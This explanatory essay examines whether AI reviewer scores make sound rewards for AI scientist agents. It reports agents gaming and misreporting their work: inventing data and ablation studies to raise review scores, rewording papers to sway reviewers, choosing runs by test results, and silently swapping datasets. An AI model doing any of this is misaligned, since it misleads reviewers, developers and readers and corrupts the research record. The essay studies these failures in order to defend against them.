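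Weng and colleagues state repeatedly in their paper that the model's results are fabricated. On the project page for *CycleResearcher*, they call the results "entirely fictional" and advise users to run the proposed experiments themselves. The licence requires users to name their institution and disclose any generated text they submit. Weng and colleagues also added watermarks and a detector that recognised the model's papers with about 98% accuracy.

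These safeguards mainly protect conferences from undisclosed machine-written papers. The detector recognises a style of writing, so it would flag a machine-written report whether the experiment was real or imaginary. Users must disclose only that a language model helped with the text, including the results section. A reader could easily take that to mean help with wording.

### What changed afterwards

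Some later work improved the reviewer. DeepReviewer searches the literature to judge novelty and looks for evidence in the paper to support each criticism. Given two ICLR 2025 papers, it picked the better one 64% of the time, compared with 59% for the older CycleReviewer. More recent models write better reviews still. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60% of those from an agent based on GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But human scientists had written those papers about real studies, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the agent would handle a paper optimised to get a good review from it.

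Miyai and colleagues ran real experiments. They borrowed CycleResearcher's use of review feedback, but only to revise drafts, not to train a model. When the automated review said a draft had too few ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), the writing agent often made some up, and the score rose. Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Detailed, well-organised summaries of the real results helped more, but some final papers still described experiments that were never run. In one group of papers, the drafts that scored higher than the one Miyai and colleagues chose also contained more made-up numbers and claims.

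Other projects stopped relying on the reviewer's score. Weng, Zhu and others went on to build DeepScientist, which searches for methods that perform better in experiments. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a finding must pass more thorough tests before it can guide the system's later choices. Of roughly 5,000 ideas that DeepScientist generated, only 21 led to what its developers considered real innovations. CycleResearcher could not have been used to measure such a success rate, because its results were invented.

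*Scientist World* (2026) applies the same principle to training. It turns published papers into tasks a computer can run, and scores an agent by how much its method improves on the human researchers'. A small model trained on this reward proposes ideas, and a stronger model with fixed weights carries them out. On the median task it had not trained on, the small model's ideas did as well as those of leading systems. A persuasive results section doesn't raise the reward, because the reward comes from running the method.

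## Do reviewer scores respond to the results, the methods or the writing?

Many developers still use reviewer scores, and what an agent learns from a score depends on what raises it. The best way to find out what raises a score is to change only one feature of a paper and have the same reviewer score both versions. Researchers have done this with reasoning and wording. The evidence about results is weaker because most of it comes from comparing different papers.

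### Papers with invented results

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested whether a language model could get good reviews for experiments that never took place. They kept some of The AI Scientist's writing prompts and removed the experiments. GPT-5 received a topic and a strategy for making the paper persuasive, then invented data, drew figures and wrote a full paper. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper, and their average overall score decided whether it passed. GPT-5 never saw the reviews, so it couldn't tailor its papers to the reviewers.

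Jiang and colleagues set two pass marks by having the same three models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. The stricter mark, an average score of 7, was meant to pass the same share of real papers as the conference had accepted, about 32%. The looser mark was 6.67, and the conference had accepted an estimated half or more of the real papers that scored at least that much.

The table shows how often the fabricated papers passed and how often at least one of the three reviews raised a concern about research integrity.

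| Strategy | Passed at 7 | Passed at 6.67 | Integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary gains | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Add impressive-looking statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| All five strategies together | 52% | 69% | 52% |
| Polish the presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Include a proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| Choose flattering comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |

At both thresholds, papers that claimed extraordinary gains passed 23 percentage points more often than papers that were only polished. The percentages imply about 100 papers per strategy, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

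The gap suggests that reporting better results raises the score, but it does not isolate that effect. GPT-5 wrote a separate set of papers for each strategy, so the two sets also differ in their methods, invented data and prose. The instruction to claim large gains also required GPT-5 to present them as an advance for the field, which could have raised scores by itself. The true effect of results could also be larger than the gap. The polished papers had invented results too, and GPT-5 probably made those favourable to be convincing. If so, the experiment compared large successes with ordinary ones and did not measure how a failure would have scored.

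Flattering results didn't always raise scores. Papers with comparisons chosen to favour the new method received the lowest scores. Their main tables also omitted measures of uncertainty, and the reviewers may have marked the papers down for that.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which models how AI authors and reviewers adapt to each other, points out that the 82% figure describes the decisions of automated reviewers, not a conference's acceptance rate.

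Among the papers with extraordinary gains, o3 flagged 38% for integrity concerns, compared with 5% for o4-mini and 2% for GPT-4.1. But o3 still passed a third of the papers it flagged. o4-mini passed all the papers it flagged, though there were only about four.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to check 50 real and 50 fabricated papers for fabrication while reviewing them, and to quote their evidence. The share of papers with an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra passes may have gone to real ones. The initial 28% also looks low. Based on the rates in the main experiment, about 40% of such a mixture should have passed under the original prompt, so part of the rise could be chance.

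Asking the reviewers to be more suspicious didn't make their scores stricter or make them good at spotting fabrication. With the new prompt, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones, and GPT-4.1 flagged no papers of either kind.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's papers scored highly without measured results, even though nobody had told the agent to deceive. The agent wrote papers from the keywords of 100 human-written ICLR submissions. Running experiments would have taken too long, so it predicted its results. An automated reviewer accepted 78% of the agent's papers and 49% of the human ones. Human judges then compared the papers in 15 of the pairs with the largest differences in score, where the agent's papers averaged 6.5 and the human ones 5.7. The judges preferred the human paper in 57% of cases and the agent's in 33%.

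DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the agent's papers, and language models tend to prefer text like their own. The pattern also appeared with reviewers from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, so a preference for one company's style can't be the whole explanation. The agent may have predicted unusually good results, or the reviewers may have liked its prose, and nobody can separate these two explanations when every part of the paper differs.

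### Errors in the reasoning

The experiments on methods are better controlled. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, treat a paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a main finding. They used a language model to extract this chain from each of 133 papers accepted at leading conferences on AI and language processing, and then to break one link at a time.

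Some edits overstated the main finding. For example, a system that had beaten certain rivals now "outperforms all existing models". Others added to the conclusion a result that no experiment had produced. A third kind weakened or reversed a result but left the conclusion unchanged. Together, these edits produced 391 flawed versions. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 harmless versions, with changes such as British spelling, small typos or a different layout.

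The study tested a dozen reviewing set-ups, including simple prompts, a system of several cooperating models, and models trained on real reviews. It recorded each review's overall score, share of positive comments and amount of discussion about soundness. No reviewer showed a significant difference between the flawed and harmless versions on any of these measures.

An experiment can also find no significant difference because it is too small or too noisy. To check for this, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score. Their analysis easily detected this reviewer's reaction, which averaged 1.7 times the normal variation between reviews across the three measures, compared with 0.13 times for the most sensitive real reviewer. The experiment therefore rules out a strong reaction to the flaws, but not a weak one.

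The flaws were also fairly subtle. Each flawed version of a full-length paper had two or three edits on average. Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about which edits did. Human reviewers might have missed many of the flaws too. The AI reviewers included models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now well behind the best.

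*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to remove or hide essential technical details in 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024. GPT-4o then reviewed both versions of each paper. On average, the overall score fell by 0.07 points out of 10. It fell by 0.04 points when the edits instead added typos and disorganised text, and by the same amount when they exaggerated the paper's novelty.

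The soundness score should have fallen most when the details were removed, but it showed no significant change. The presentation score did fall, as though the missing details were a problem of clarity. That effect is real but tiny, with an average drop that rounds to zero at two decimal places. GPT-4o both made the edits and judged them, so it may have removed too little to matter.

In another test, GPT-4o acted as area chair and read the human reviews and the authors' replies along with the paper. Damaging the paper raised the score by up to 0.48 points. For any given prompt, the increase was about the same whether the edit removed details, added typos or exaggerated novelty. The cause may therefore be something the edited papers had in common, such as having been processed by GPT-4o, so a study of this kind needs harmless rewrites for comparison.

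Language models can find some errors when asked. In an early test, Liu and Shah (*ReviewerGPT?*, 2023) planted one error in each of 13 short papers, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. It did better when asked a specific question than when asked only for a review. A model may therefore not look for a flaw it could find, or may find it and not lower its score much.

Other flaws are hard to detect from the paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit of hidden methodological failures in two AI research systems. The auditor was 54% accurate with only the manuscript, barely better than chance, and 82% accurate when it also had the files from the research process.

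### The same evidence in different words

Scores are much more sensitive to how a paper presents its work. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested presentation-only edits on over 500 recent preprints in machine learning, computer vision and language processing. An agent could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could also rephrase the methods without changing the facts, but it couldn't touch the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. In each of up to eight rounds, the agent revised the paper, the reviewer read it again, and the agent kept the new version only if the reviews had improved.

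Yang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the score rose by at least one point out of 10. By that standard, the edits succeeded on 75.1% of papers, and the mean gain was 1.21 points. Claude Sonnet 4 was the easiest reviewer to influence, with an 87% success rate, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 80% and GPT-5-mini with 58%. Most papers started with scores in the rejection range, and the average score after editing was still only 5.3 to 6.0, depending on the reviewer.

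Smoother prose explains little of the gain. The agent kept 49% of the revisions that changed how the paper compared itself with earlier work, but only 28% of those that included local polishing. In one case, the reviewer first criticized a paper for using only two datasets. The revision described the same two datasets as complementary, and the reviewer repeated that description as a strength. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6.

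Emphasising strengths worked more reliably than answering criticism. The reviewer's assessment of strengths improved in 86% of rounds, but its criticism became milder in only 68% and harsher in 32%. The criticism also became harsher in about one in six of the rounds where the overall score rose.

Some of the gain may be deserved, because a paper that interprets its findings well is more useful than one with the same findings that doesn't. Only human reviews of both versions could show how much improvement a careful reader would see. An agent that keeps only the versions with better reviews also gains some points by chance. Much of the gain is possible without trying to game the reviewer. On a subset of the papers, an agent that only revised in response to reviews gained 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4, while the gaming agent gained 1.53.

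Weak evidence still limited scores. When a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, such as testing on a single dataset, its score tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5.

Smaller changes can affect scores too. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes an attack that rewords only the abstract, tested on 100 papers from AI conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. In one example, three rewordings each moved GPT-5.4 Mini from a borderline rejection to a borderline acceptance. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that language-model reviewers strongly preferred versions written in more confident language, and that this preference was often strong enough to change their decision.

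Those abstract edits used the reviewer's scores as a guide, but scores can rise without that feedback. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues had a language model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point gain is much smaller than 1.21 points, but probably closer to what ordinary editing by a language model achieves.

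The higher scores do not mean the papers' claims are better supported, a distinction that *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) also makes. An agent rewarded for higher scores would still learn that rewriting the discussion earns more reward than repairing the method, and rewriting takes far fewer resources than running another experiment.

### When permission to fabricate helped less

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel and colleagues found that an agent free to invent results gained less in reviewer scores than an agent limited to cosmetic changes. This suggests that reviewers don't mainly reward impressive results.

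The experiment used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for several leading conferences on language processing. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, for ten rounds. The cosmetic prompt ruled out any change of substance. The adversarial prompt encouraged whatever would get the paper accepted, including fabricated results. A third prompt asked for improvements without forbidding or encouraging deeper changes. As a control, the same model reviewed the unedited papers ten times.

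The table compares each paper's score at the start with its score after ten rounds. The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a standard deviation. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small.

| Setting | Score fell | No change | Score rose | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| General improvements | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Fabrication allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |
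| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |

Hatzel and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak effect of fabrication. Changing the methods or results in a finished paper can create contradictions with the rest of the text, which the next review may flag. The model's safety training may also have made it less likely to invent evidence. Its edits in this setting were almost all additions to the methodology, although its instructions offered more dishonest options.

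If the second explanation is right, the experiment hardly tested invented results. The first would help explain why the results differ from those in *BadScientist*, where GPT-5 invented the data before writing and could make the whole paper consistent with it. An agent that fabricates from the start may do better than one that alters a finished paper. The comparison is loose because the two experiments also used different reviewers and different kinds of paper.

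In the control, where papers were not edited, 27% got a higher score the second time, so the 36% in the cosmetic setting includes many that would have risen anyway. This variation in scores also helps explain why the effect is so much smaller than the one Yang and colleagues found. Their agent kept a revision only when its reviews improved, while Hatzel and colleagues used the last version whether its score had gone up or down. Using the last version gives a better idea of the edits' average effect, but keeping only improvements is closer to how a developer who selects papers by score would use them.

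### Good reviews and resistance to gaming

An automated reviewer can be easy to influence and still write excellent reviews. In November 2026, Inside Higher Ed reported on a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington, who run a service at Harvard that pays academics to review colleagues' drafts. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each of 134 human reviews of 124 papers. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, although King had expected the study to justify human reviewing.

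The editors' judgments are strong evidence that AI reviews can be more useful than good human ones, because the human reviewers were paid and motivated, though the editors saw only ten pairs of reviews. But the editors judged the text of the reviews, and nobody tested whether a score would stay the same if an author reworded the paper. The papers also came from academics who wanted feedback.

A reviewer can do well on ordinary papers and still be easy to game, because resistance to gaming depends on the papers it judges worst. If a reviewer judges 99 out of 100 drafts correctly and badly overrates the other one, it is an excellent reviewer for an academic with a single draft. But an agent that writes 100 drafts and submits the one with the highest score will usually submit the overrated one.

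A review's comments can also be more informative than its score. In one case, o3 questioned the integrity of a fabricated paper but still gave it a passing score. Its comments would have alerted an editor to the paper's most important problem, while an agent trained on the score would have learned that the paper was good enough.

### Swapping only the result

None of these experiments isolates the effect of results. To do that, researchers could take one paper, write a second version in which the idea failed, and have the same reviewer score each version separately. Researchers have tested human referees this way, and this should be easier with language models, which can review the same paper many times without remembering it.

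To test whether scores respond to the results, a study can compare two versions of a paper that report different results. Both versions should have the same question, method, sample size and standard errors, so that their evidence is equally precise. The tables, figures, abstract and conclusions should all match that version's result, or the reviewer may react to a contradiction instead. Both versions should sound equally confident, because confident wording raises scores. A third version, with the original result but different wording, would show how much rewording alone changes the score. Human experts should check that nothing else has changed.

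Each version also needs several reviews. Hatzel and colleagues ran four open models three times on each paper, and for 40.5% of papers the scores were not all the same. A test with 150 papers and five reviews of each of two versions would take only 1,500 reviews. If repeated reviews of a paper had a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the effect was similar for every paper, the average difference between the versions would have a standard error of about 0.04 points. An effect of 0.15 points would then be easy to detect.

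Most of the methods needed to answer this question already exist. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes an experiment on 150 papers that changed only a statement about the use of AI. It simulates a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and reviews the unchanged version a second time to show how many accepted papers would be rejected through re-reviewing alone. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) similarly varies authors' affiliations. When papers carried a prestigious affiliation, one model, QwQ-32B, accepted 21% of those it had otherwise rejected.

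Results are harder to swap than affiliations, because researchers decide what to do next partly based on what they have found. A paper about a successful method often also tests which parts of the method matter. Nobody would have run those tests if the method had failed, so changing only the numbers would leave an odd paper. Short studies of a single question would avoid most of this problem. Either answer to the question should also be believable, because a reviewer has good reason to suspect a mistake when a well-established method appears to fail.

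A lower contribution score for the study that reports a failure could be legitimate, but a lower soundness score would be hard to defend, because the two studies would be equally sound.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on full papers with language-model reviewers. One AI-written paper about a failed idea did get good scores from human reviewers, but at a workshop that invites such papers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models may be poor at recognising flawed work because they learn from a literature with too few failures. It proposes an experiment on a different question, whether showing reviewers examples of failed research improves their reviews.

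The closest published tests are small or change something slightly different. Liu and Shah included one pair of abstracts designed to reveal a bias towards positive results, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, chose wrongly in all three attempts. *Surface or Substance?*, a bachelor's thesis by Al-Amodi (2026), had GPT-4o-mini score abstracts from 1 to 100. Removing figures such as percentages and dataset sizes lowered the score by about 2 points, and adding plausible ones to abstracts without them raised it by 1.6. This tests whether including numbers affects the score, but not whether better numbers do. Both tests also used only abstracts, which may offer little to judge besides the results, as Discover noted of a study of human reviewers.

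Dycke and Gurevych's edits that weakened a result come closest to testing whether scores respond to results, because they changed full papers. One edit lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807. If the numbers strongly affected reviewer scores, these edits should have lowered the scores, but the flawed versions as a group had no significant effect. However, the edits left the conclusions unchanged, so each paper still claimed the same success. The scores may have depended on those claims and only a little on the numbers behind them.

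A fuller version of the swapped-result test could check this by changing the numbers and the claims separately. Each paper would have four versions: a success described as a success, a failure described as a failure, and two in which the description contradicts the numbers. If the score depends on the numbers, an agent has to get good results or fake them. If it depends mostly on the claims, an agent can report poor results accurately in its tables and still earn the higher score by calling them a success.

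## How do research agents come by results that score well?

If a reviewer's score does depend on the numbers, an agent needs favourable numbers to score well. CycleResearcher made them up. An agent that runs real experiments can instead run many and report only the ones that came out well.

### The best of ten runs

Suppose an agent tests a change to a training method that has no effect. The measured gain still varies between runs because each run starts from different random numbers. If it varies around zero with a standard deviation of one percentage point and the agent runs the experiment ten times, the average of the ten runs will be close to zero, but the best run will, on average, show a gain of about 1.5 points. There is an 82% chance that at least one run shows a gain of more than one point, and a 21% chance that at least one shows more than two.

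If an agent does ten runs and reports only the best one, every number in the paper is a measured result, but the paper is misleading because it leaves out the other nine. A reviewer who sees only the paper can't know about them.

This can happen without the agent intending it, for example if its instructions are to keep working until its method beats the old one. If the old method has a fixed score, a useless change has an even chance of beating it on each run. The agent will need two runs on average, and the winning run will score 0.8 points higher than the old method on average.

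The standard precaution against this in machine learning is to split the data into three parts. Researchers train the model on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to measure the version they chose. If that version won by luck on the validation data, the luck won't raise its test score.

The precaution fails if researchers use the test data to choose among models. How much this inflates the result depends mostly on the size of the test set. If five equally good classifiers are each about 80% accurate and make independent errors, picking the one that scores best on 10,000 test examples inflates its measured accuracy by about half a percentage point. With 500 examples, the inflation is about two points.

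Researchers can also get different results by analysing the same data differently. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, note that independent human teams testing the same hypothesis on the same dataset regularly reach conflicting conclusions. They show that AI analysts reproduce this spread cheaply and at scale, so an agent can choose from many defensible conclusions.

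P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until the desired result appears. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), AI scientist systems do this often and without human direction. It cites two studies as evidence, but the findings of one, by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, support a narrower claim.

### Four tests of two systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The AI Scientist v2 is the more open-ended version of Lu and colleagues' system. To control the data, Luo and colleagues made up a task in which the agent has to build a model that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two groups according to a rule. They used the task to look for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into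 training, reporting only flattering metrics, and choosing runs by their test results.

In the benchmark test, each system could choose from 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. Agent Laboratory mostly chose by position. In 82% of the 945 runs where it chose a dataset, it picked from the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best known accuracy on each dataset, it picked an easy one in 47% of the ideas that named a dataset, compared with 18% when it couldn't see those figures. About two-thirds of its ideas named no dataset.

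The leakage test randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Nobody can predict a random flip, so even a perfect model should score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the test labels had leaked. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. Luo and colleagues found no leakage. The system had often used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and the data it used may not have had the flipped labels. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs. The papers from those two runs didn't mention the change, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either.

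The systems did measure these high scores, but readers would assume that the scores came from the supplied benchmark. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours quick solutions that perform well. Saving time may sometimes be the whole explanation. Agent Laboratory scored only 66% when it generated its own data, and the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping.

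*Beyond Execution* (2026) audited agents on 30 tasks that involved reproducing published research and found similar shortcuts. The most common failures were leaving experiments incomplete (53%) and silently weakening the protocol (20%). Checking only whether the code ran without an error would miss both.

To test whether research agents report whichever metric gives the higher score, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They then flipped labels so that one score fell more than the other. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed the shape-weighted score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score, even when it was the lower one. When the instructions listed the colour-weighted score first, Agent Laboratory reported both scores in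 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape-weighted score, which was higher. Those three runs would fit a preference for higher scores, but the order of the scores in the instructions mattered far more.

The AI Scientist v2 reported both scores in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 others it reported neither and used different measures, some of which it had designed itself. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but the substitutions leave some doubt because a system that designs its own metric could end up with one that favors its method.

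### Choosing runs by their test results

The clearest evidence of bias came from how the systems choose among their own runs. Both have a component, which Luo and colleagues call the reward function, that compares finished runs and picks one to build on. It is given the plan, the code and the results, including those on the test data.

Luo and colleagues took five runs from each of 20 projects, choosing runs that ranked the same on the training, validation and test data. They made a second version of each set with only the test results reversed, so that the run with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system chose a run from each version ten times per project, which gave 200 choices per version. The table shows which runs the systems picked.

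| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test results reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

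Between the two versions, The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the run with the worst training and validation results to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less. If the systems had ignored the test results, their choices would have been about the same in both versions.

This is close to the swapped-result test that nobody seems to have run on reviewers of full papers. It shows that results can act as a reward inside an agent before any reviewer sees the paper.

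The reversed sets are unusual, though. A run that does very well on validation data and badly on test data looks broken, and a sensible researcher might avoid it too. The mistake is to choose a run for its test result and then report that result as if the test data had played no part in the choice. The developers could prevent this by hiding the test results from the component that selects runs.

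### Finding the problem afterwards

Luo and colleagues then tried to detect the failures in finished projects. For each type of failure, they assembled 200 projects, half with the failure and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project from the paper alone, then from the paper, code and logs together. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with all three. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites figures of 54% and 82%, which come from the later version of the study, published in *PNAS* in 2026.

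Biased choice of runs was the hardest failure to catch. In the 2025 version, Gemini found 32% of these cases from the paper alone and 67% with the code and logs.

Accuracy with the paper alone is low partly because of how Luo and colleagues built the test. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers added examples by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. If they left the paper as it was, it contained no sign of the leakage. This may be realistic, because an agent that makes such a mistake without noticing won't mention it in the paper.

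Even with the code and logs, Gemini wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the failure. If one project in ten had it, fewer than a quarter of the flags would be correct. Gemini also had instructions for recognising each failure, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can detect nine discarded runs from a paper that doesn't mention them.

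### An agent that stops when it wins

Miyai and colleagues point out that Luo and colleagues studied early systems that lacked modern coding agents. The Miyai group's system, Jr. AI Scientist, uses Anthropic's Claude Code and can work on the large codebases of real research projects. It starts with a published paper and its code, as a new research student might, and tries to improve on the method.

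The agent first gets an idea to run without errors. It then modifies the method until it outperforms the published one, with a limit of 50 attempts. After that it runs ablation studies and writes the paper.

Its stopping rule is much like the one in the example above, except that each attempt is a new modification and some modifications really help. But Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have found some of its solutions by chance, and that these might not work on other datasets. They submitted papers from an earlier version to Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems write and review the papers. The AI reviewers criticized the small size of the improvements, which luck can produce more easily than large ones, and the conference rejected the papers.

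Miyai and colleagues also selected among ideas, generating about ten for each starting paper. They rejected some themselves, others failed to beat the published method, and one succeeded. Trying ideas until one works is normal in engineering, and it's harmless if a fresh test confirms the winner. Without that test, readers need to know about the failures to judge how impressive the success is.

Repeated attempts can also produce mistakes that look like improvements. One of the starting papers was about recognising images that belong to none of a set of known categories. Researchers usually test such methods on batches that contain only familiar images or only unfamiliar ones. Jr. AI Scientist often added a step that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the whole batch. These statistics depended on which kind of image the batch contained, so they could reveal whether an image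 was familiar. Performance improved, but the method would lose this advantage if the two kinds of image were mixed within a batch.

This agent seems not to have known the convention, rather than to have deliberately exploited a metric. Miyai and colleagues noticed the error because they knew the field, and they expect such errors to persist even as coding agents improve. They found no methods of this kind in the three papers they released.

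When the agent revised its papers, it rewrote the text over three rounds in response to reviews from a GPT-4o reviewer. It raised its score during these rounds by inventing the ablation studies that the reviewer had asked for. This was probably in part because the system finishes its experiments before it starts writing, so the agent could only change the text when the reviewer asked for new evidence. The agent that Vats and colleagues built could at least run new experiments when a reviewer asked for them.

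The experiments that the agent invented in the released papers were minor ones in the ablation and analysis sections, where even human reviewers might overlook them. The agent also exaggerated what its figures showed and gave plausible but unfounded explanations for why its method worked. Letting it run more experiments would reduce its need to invent results but would also give it more results to choose from.

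### How selection can change methods

Choosing the best of ten runs makes one paper misleading but doesn't change how the agent does its next project. Selection can also act on research methods. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) modelled this for human laboratories.

In their model, each of 100 labs tests hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. A lab has a power *W*, the probability that it detects a true effect, and puts an effort *e*, from 1 to 100, into avoiding mistakes. Its false-positive rate, the probability that it finds support for a false hypothesis, is

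$$\alpha=\frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}$$

More effort lowers this rate but also slows the lab down. The probability that it starts a new study in a given time step is

$$h(e)=1-0.2\log_{10}e$$

Labs can publish every positive result for a new hypothesis but no negative ones. The table shows what follows from these rules when labs have 80% power.

| Effort | Studies per 100 time steps | False-positive rate | Publications per 100 time steps | Share of publications that are false |
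|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's model of scientific labs, the most careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one, mainly because it gets more false positives. At each time step an old lab closes, and a lab with many publications founds a new one that copies its methods with occasional small changes. When every lab started at an effort of 75 and the model ran for a million steps, effort fell steadily and false findings came to dominate. Careless methods spread because the labs that use them publish more, even though no lab in the model cheats or even responds to incentives.

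Replication slowed this process but did not stop it. Smaldino and McElreath made half the studies replications and penalized a lab by the equivalent of 100 publications when its finding failed to replicate. Effort still ended up near the minimum. Some careless labs avoided a failed replication by luck, and they were the most successful of all.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error that kept labs' tendency to replicate from evolving when it was supposed to. In the corrected version, labs briefly do almost nothing but careless replications, then return to careless new research. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, and their main conclusion stands.

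A model can only show that the mechanism is possible. For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it had not improved over about 50 years despite repeated calls for larger studies. The model would predict this, but cost and misunderstanding could also explain it.

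For AI scientist agents, the model applies best where methods carry over from one project to the next. Training on reviewer scores carries methods over through the agent's weights. Developers also carry them over when they try two versions of an agent and keep the one whose papers score higher. If that version scores higher because it tunes the baseline less carefully, the developers have selected for carelessness without knowing it.

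Another difference is that labs in the model gain from publishing more, while an agent trained on reviewer scores usually gains from scoring higher on each paper. An agent rewarded this way gets no credit for the speed that carelessness allows, but a larger share of its studies still come out positive if it is careless. With the numbers above, 26% of studies come out positive at an effort of 15, compared with 12.5% at an effort of 75. How much this raises the agent's scores depends on how strongly the reviewer prefers positive results.

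Smaldino and McElreath expect their conclusion to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if less effort means more output. The follow-up paper *Open science and modified funding lotteries* reconsiders the assumption that negative results go unpublished, because more journals now accept them. A reward that didn't depend on the results would remove the advantage of false positives, though a limit on time or computing power could still favour careless work.

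Reviewers can also adapt. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* models authors who choose between exploratory research and work designed for acceptance, and reviewers who choose between careful checking and relying on superficial signals. More work designed for acceptance can overload reviewers, who then check less, which rewards such work even more. With the paper's illustrative numbers, authors do better with work designed for acceptance once a quarter of reviews are superficial. The scientific value of accepted work eventually falls by 40%, although the number of accepted papers stays the same. This 40% follows directly from an assumption that work designed for acceptance is worth 60% as much as exploratory work, so it isn't a forecast.

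In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless labs prosper partly because nobody can replicate everything. But when AI agents do their research on computers, a developer could rerun the main experiment of every paper before counting its score. The rerun would need new random seeds, and preferably new test data, because an identical rerun would reproduce any lucky result.

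## Can a reward be results-blind when the grader reads the results?

If a developer reran every paper's main experiment, agents would find it harder to earn reward from lucky or made-up results, but a real success could still earn more than an equally careful failure. Removing that difference would require a results-blind reward, meaning one that favourable results don't raise. Results-blindness is hard to define for an automated reviewer of finished papers, because it sees only the results the agent wrote down.

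### Three meanings of results-blind

A developer who calls a reward results-blind could mean any of three things.

A reward is *measurement-blind* if the score of a given paper doesn't depend on what its experiments actually produced. Every reviewer that sees only the paper is measurement-blind. If an experiment found a gain of 0.2 percentage points and the paper reports a gain of 2, the reviewer will treat the paper as if the experiment had found 2. Miyai and colleagues point out that an agent could invent all of its ablation studies and current AI reviewers would have no way to tell.

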